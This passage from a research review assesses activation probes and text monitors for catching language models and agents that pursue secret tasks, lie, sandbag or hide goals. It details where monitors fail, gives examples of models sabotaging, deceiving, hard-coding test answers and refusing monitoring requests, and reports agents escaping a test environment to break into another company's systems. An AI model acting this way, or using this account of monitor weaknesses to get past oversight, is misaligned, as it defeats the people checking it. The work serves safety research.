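The team tested the probes on software agents carrying out a user's task while secretly pursuing another. In the SHADE-Arena scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the BashArena scenarios, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%. On the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than the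 language model Kimi K3. The probes' performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

The training data consisted mostly of artificial conversations, so success on long agent tasks is evidence of transfer. However, the agents had been instructed to pursue the secret task, so the results may not hold for sabotage that nobody requested. Some leading commercial models also refused too many of the monitoring requests to serve as a fair baseline.

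Another test used lies that models tell without being instructed to. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and every probe separated these answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The team excluded answers that a language model judge rated as neither clearly truthful nor maximally deceptive, which makes the task easier than monitoring real conversations.

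A third test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Each model denied both its own goal and goals it didn't have, so the wording of a denial can't show whether it is a lie. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. Earlier probes had failed on such models, so better data and probe designs seem to have fixed a real weakness. But asking the model whether it had told the truth, and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies, worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. The study therefore doesn't show that, for hidden goals, reading activations adds much to asking the model.

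### Deciding what counts as a lie

All these scores depend on someone's decision about which answers are lies. Levinstein and Herrmann had doubted that any usable set of true statements isolates truth, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda had doubted that the field has clear examples of strategic deception. Recent studies mostly deal with these problems by choosing a narrower target.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the same model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it calls the Earth flat. One could also say that the model is playing a role and deceiving nobody, in which case a probe that doesn't flag the statement is correct. The team chose its definition for safety reasons, because the user reads the same falsehood either way.

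Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief: clear proof of the fact in the conversation, such as the result of a tool the model has just used; a different answer from the model when the pressure to lie is removed; or training that required the model to learn the fact. This definition avoids having to establish an intention to deceive, but it leaves out misleading statements that are literally true, which made up much of the spontaneous deception that the July detector missed.

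When a language model assigns the labels used to test a probe, its instructions also affect those labels, which limits how reliable the probe can be shown to be. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 200 answers from one model. It labelled 23.5% deceptive when given two categories, and 30.0% when new instructions added a third, "ambiguous", and covered subtler attempts to mislead. The two sets of labels differed on 27 answers, of which a person judged 9 deceptive, 7 ambiguous and 11 truthful. For a model trained under pressure to deceive, the rates were 57.5% and 74.0%.

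Doubtful labels also make a probe's failures hard to interpret. The October team trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe detected the denials to enterprise customers almost perfectly, but flagged only 2% of the denials when free users asked the same question. The team suggests that, with free users, the model "believes" it has no hidden goal.

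The probe's worst result, an AUROC of 0.63, came from a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues argue that this model may not represent itself as having that goal until its context shows it acting on the goal. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They also used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This independent check is essential, because no result would count against the probe if researchers could explain away every miss by changing the label.

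## 2026: Whether probes help the people who must act on them

Even a probe that detects the right concept can be useless to the person who receives its alarms. Suppose a service gets a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its probe catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The probe will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one in 112 requests that a reviewer checks will be harmful.

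### Rare attacks and false alarms

The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends on how common harmful requests are:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where π is the share of harmful requests, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. In the example, precision is 0.9%. Catching every harmful request would raise it only to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless requests.

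Most test sets hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents that follow an attacker's planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The paper's own detectors read records of tool calls, not activations, but the same formula applies. If 2% of sessions were attacks, one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, the same error rates would make about 80% of its alarms correct.

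The detector's precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues could move it between 3.9% and 11.7% just by changing how many of those sessions were difficult.

A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a second check, as in Google's combination of a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 81 real attacks and about 100 harmless requests, so 45% of the final alarms would be correct. In practice, a harmless request that looks like an attack may well trigger both detectors.

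### From a good score to a usable alarm

Gao sorts claims about probes into three levels. At the lowest level, a probe fixed in advance ranks new cases well, which means that the activations contain readable information about the label. At the middle level, using the activations improves on a detector given the same text at the same moment. At the highest level, the probe works as an alarm. The operator sets a threshold on independent cases, and that threshold must keep false alarms on new cases within a set limit while still catching enough of the cases the probe should flag. Gao set this minimum at 80% for this study.

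None of the four monitors in the study reached the highest level. The table compares a text-only detector with one that combined text and activations. The last two columns show the share of positive cases caught at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of harmless cases.

| What the detector predicts | AUROC, text | AUROC, text and activations | Caught, text | Caught, text and activations |
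|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation has high stakes | 0.940 | 0.957 | 38% | 64% |
| The model will refuse the request | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% |
| The agent will carry out a planted instruction | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5% | 3% |
| The browser agent will fail at its task | 0.850 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the first two settings, activations raised detection by 26 and 11 percentage points. The AUROC rose by only 0.02 and 0.04, so it understated their value here. At a 10% budget, the gains shrank to 8 and 4 points, the first of which was within the margin of error. The first comparison was also easier for activations to win, because its text detector used only words, while the detectors in the other settings also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. Without them, the gain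 at the 5% budget was 8 points.

The probe that caught none of 38 cases despite an AUROC of 0.92 comes from the third setting. It was a secondary version that averaged activations over the whole request. The main version, which read only the last token, and the text detector each caught two of the 38, so the difficulty was not specific to activations. When allowed a 10% false-alarm rate, the main version caught 20 of the 38 but raised false alarms in 18.7% of harmless cases. Gao calculates that an excess this large would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold.

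All these samples are small. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance, but the third setting had only 38. Catching none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Both agent experiments used a single layer of one model with 7 billion weights. Gao concludes only that a good probe score doesn't establish that the probe is usable as an alarm, not that activation monitors fail in general.

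### Setting the threshold

Gao's figure of 40% is for ten independent steps, each with a 5% false positive rate. The chance that a harmless task gets through all ten without an alarm is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so 40% of harmless tasks set off at least one. After 20 steps, 64% will have done so.

Real steps are rarely independent. If the same few tasks trigger false alarms at every step, the false alarm rate per task stays at 5%. If no task triggers more than one, the rate reaches 50% after ten steps. An operator who knows only the rate per step can't calculate the rate per task and has to count false alarms per task.

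If the steps of a ten-step task are independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of tasks requires a false positive rate p per step that satisfies 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p must be about 0.5%. This helps explain how a probe with a high AUROC can catch so few harmful attempts. If the scores of harmful and harmless attempts followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 would catch 63% of harmful attempts at a 5% false positive rate, but only 28% at 0.5%. Gao's probe caught even fewer, so its highest scores for harmless attempts must have overlapped with the scores for harmful ones more than they would under those bell curves.

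*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) gives another example, in which agents were recruited to leak information. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking tool calls but also flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent refused. Even in this test set, only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. With a stricter threshold, set by episode instead of by call, the probe caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes.

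The minimum of 59 cases for a 5% budget follows from a similar calculation. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. It is too low only if all m fall outside the highest-scoring 5% of such cases, which happens with probability 0.95^m. For this to be at most 5%,

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

A 10% budget requires 29 cases, and a 1% budget requires 299. The 0.009% rate from the million-request example requires about 33,000. Ten attempts at the same task count as one case because they are not independent.

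Calibrating with barely enough cases also leaves part of the allowed false-alarm rate unused. In the high-stakes setting, Gao had 69 harmless cases and had to set the threshold at the highest score among them. The combined detector then raised false alarms on 0.7% of the test cases, far below the 5% allowed. With 372 cases in the refusal setting, Gao could lower the threshold to the twelfth-highest score.

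Testing a probe on more cases does not help if the requests or the model change afterwards. For example, optimization pressure may change a model so that its probe no longer fits.

Even strong studies often skip the separate calibration. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the same steps they used to measure detection. This treats probes and text monitors alike, so the comparison is fair, but an operator can't set a threshold on cases that haven't happened yet. The 1% rate is also per step, so if steps were independent, 63% of harmless 100-step tasks would set off an alarm. The paper names false positives as a possible obstacle to realistic use.

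### Alarms that come too late

An alarm can be correct but come too late to prevent anything. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (*Detection Is Not Early Warning*, 2026) studied a failure with a clear starting point, in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They sampled responses of up to 4,096 tokens from three models, marked where each loop began, and set thresholds so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses raised an alarm.

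The baseline is a rule that flags the last token of any response that reaches the length limit. Every loop runs to the limit and very few healthy responses do, so the rule has a nearly perfect AUROC. But it typically flags a loop about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop began.

| Model | AUROC, length rule | AUROC, probe | Warned before the loop, length rule | Warned before the loop, random alarms | Warned before the loop, probe |
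|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.9990 | 0.9994 | 0% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9988 | 0.9986 | 0% | 34% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9995 | 0.9916 | 0% | 17% | 26% |

The last three columns count only loops that set off an alarm at some point. Random alarms can come early by luck, so a detector gives real warning only if its alarms come early more often than random ones. The probes' alarms did so on all three models. Their typical first alarm came 172 tokens before the loop started on Apertus and 137 tokens before on Llama, but 108 tokens after it started on Mistral. Rules that measured repetition in the text also had a high AUROC in most cases, but they gave early warning little more often than random alarms.

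AUROC is also a poor guide to choosing a probe for this task. When De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes, the ranking by AUROC agreed only weakly with the ranking by how much the probes warned (rank correlation 0.33). The probes also did poorly on prompts from two sources that the team had kept out of training, where they warned in time on only 20% of Llama's loops and 12% of Mistral's.

The same distinction affects security results. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, replayed recorded attacks on Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. They estimate that their probe would cut the attackers' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. They count an attack as blocked if the probe flags it by the end of the response. That is reasonable when the system holds back the answer until the check is complete, but not when an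 agent has already run a harmful command. Because the attacks were recorded, the attackers also could not adapt to the probe.

### What activations add to the text

If a language model could read the same conversation and raise the same alarms, access to activations would matter only for cost. The argument that activations add no information to the text assumes that a text detector could learn a particular model's behaviour from labeled examples. But two models can deny having a hidden goal in the same words, one honestly and the other lying. Their activations may differ because their weights differ, but an outsider who reads only the transcript doesn't know the weights and has no labeled examples of a goal that nobody has discovered yet.

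Parrack and colleagues directly compared white-box probes with black-box detectors of deception. The probes outperformed the detectors only weakly, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

The gaps are larger in some recent work on agents. Alfano and colleagues' probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in agent transcripts, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, detected 72.7%. The team set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless transcripts. The probe has about 350,000 weights and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so it can use earlier tokens when scoring each new one. It slowed the monitored model's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra graphics card with 64 simultaneous users.

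The gap reflects the probe's training data as well as the value of activations. The probe was trained on more than a million labeled passages, and a text classifier trained on the same passages might have closed part of the gap. A language model produced the labels by applying the company's policy, so a detector trained on them has an advantage in predicting more labels of the same kind.

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, the probe caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls, while a language model given no training examples caught 10 at a similar false alarm rate. A trained text classifier also caught fewer than the probe, but it read only the latest message, whereas the activations the probe reads can reflect the whole conversation. Requiring the probe and a text detector to agree brought no detectable gain, because the text detectors missed most leaks at strict thresholds.

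Probes can therefore monitor agents better than the text detectors researchers have tried so far, using a small fraction of the compute, although they didn't in Gao's third setting. Text detectors could overtake probes as they improve, so the comparison needs repeating whenever they do.

### Finding a planted fault

An auditor looking for unknown faults has no labels to train a probe on, so researchers have tested tools that describe activations without a predefined target. They plant a fault and see whether the tool helps someone find it, as in the debugging trials of saliency maps.

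*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The models were also trained not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent that questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

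With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. A second language model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that used the target's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest targets from 40.2% to 46.9%. But on models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than without them.

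A tool helps only if the auditor can turn its output into the right guess about the model. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder pointed the auditing agent to relevant features, about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. With another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, while two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

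Such results also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four internal tools on models that had acquired their behaviours through different kinds of training. The kind of training that produced the most interpretable models varied with the behaviour, the tool and the model's architecture. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that faults added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

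*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used odd behaviours that models already had instead of planted faults. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. After the team renamed the inputs a and b, it misread the function in only one of 30. The predictor, another language model, saw the original conversation and had to judge whether an edit like this would change the behaviour.

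Three tools that read activations gave the predictor no improvement over the conversation alone. Their outputs usually mentioned both the concept the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The method that turns activations into written descriptions produced an explicit link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

In a more controlled test, the internal method that did help was the gradient, the oldest way of making a saliency map. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model was given ten pieces of information and followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. Some models had also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining it.

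In an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, a predictor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model's explanations were truthful, they worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were not, gradient-based scores for the ten pieces of information in each input raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and two other tools gave no reliable benefit. They found that gradients reflected which information drove the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected what the input contained. The gain is small, and the rules behind these decisions are far simpler than a hidden motive.

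Human auditors have also had trouble. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners received five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. After 160 hours, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and flagged all three honest ones, mainly because they relied on transcripts and prompting.

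The probes did better than the transcripts and correctly indicated deception in one model. But they also reacted to harmless quirks that the opposing team had trained into the models, and the auditors had no good way to calibrate the scores or decide whether to trust them. Training was more useful in the second phase. Training on a single correct example from a test was enough to restore an underperforming model's full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, and the auditors still got only two of the five right. With one team of auditors and so few models, the game can't give reliable error rates for any method.

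### What an outside auditor would need

Developers are reluctant to show outsiders the inside of their models, so auditors need to know how much access is worth asking for. Goyal and colleagues trained many probes with different amounts of access, data and computing power. One task was to detect lies by four open language models. The probes first received only the text of the reply, then also a summary of its word probabilities, and then more and more of the model's layers, starting near the output.

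Access to one layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts made up for only part of that gain. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. If this holds for other models, an auditor looking for familiar kinds of lies may need the activations of only one layer, though for Mistral, one of the four models, the AUROC kept rising with deeper layers.

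Access helped much less with unfamiliar lies. With the most data and full access, the AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data to 0.67 on new kinds. Extra layers made the probes worse on one new kind, perhaps because the probes fitted the training lies too closely. More transcripts of the same lies also tended to reduce performance on new ones. An auditor therefore needs varied examples more than many similar ones.

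Which resources help most also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues found that, for estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger probe helped more than seeing the model's internals.

Outside investigators currently get much less than this, even after serious incidents. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not have collected new activations from it or measured a probe's false positive rate on it.
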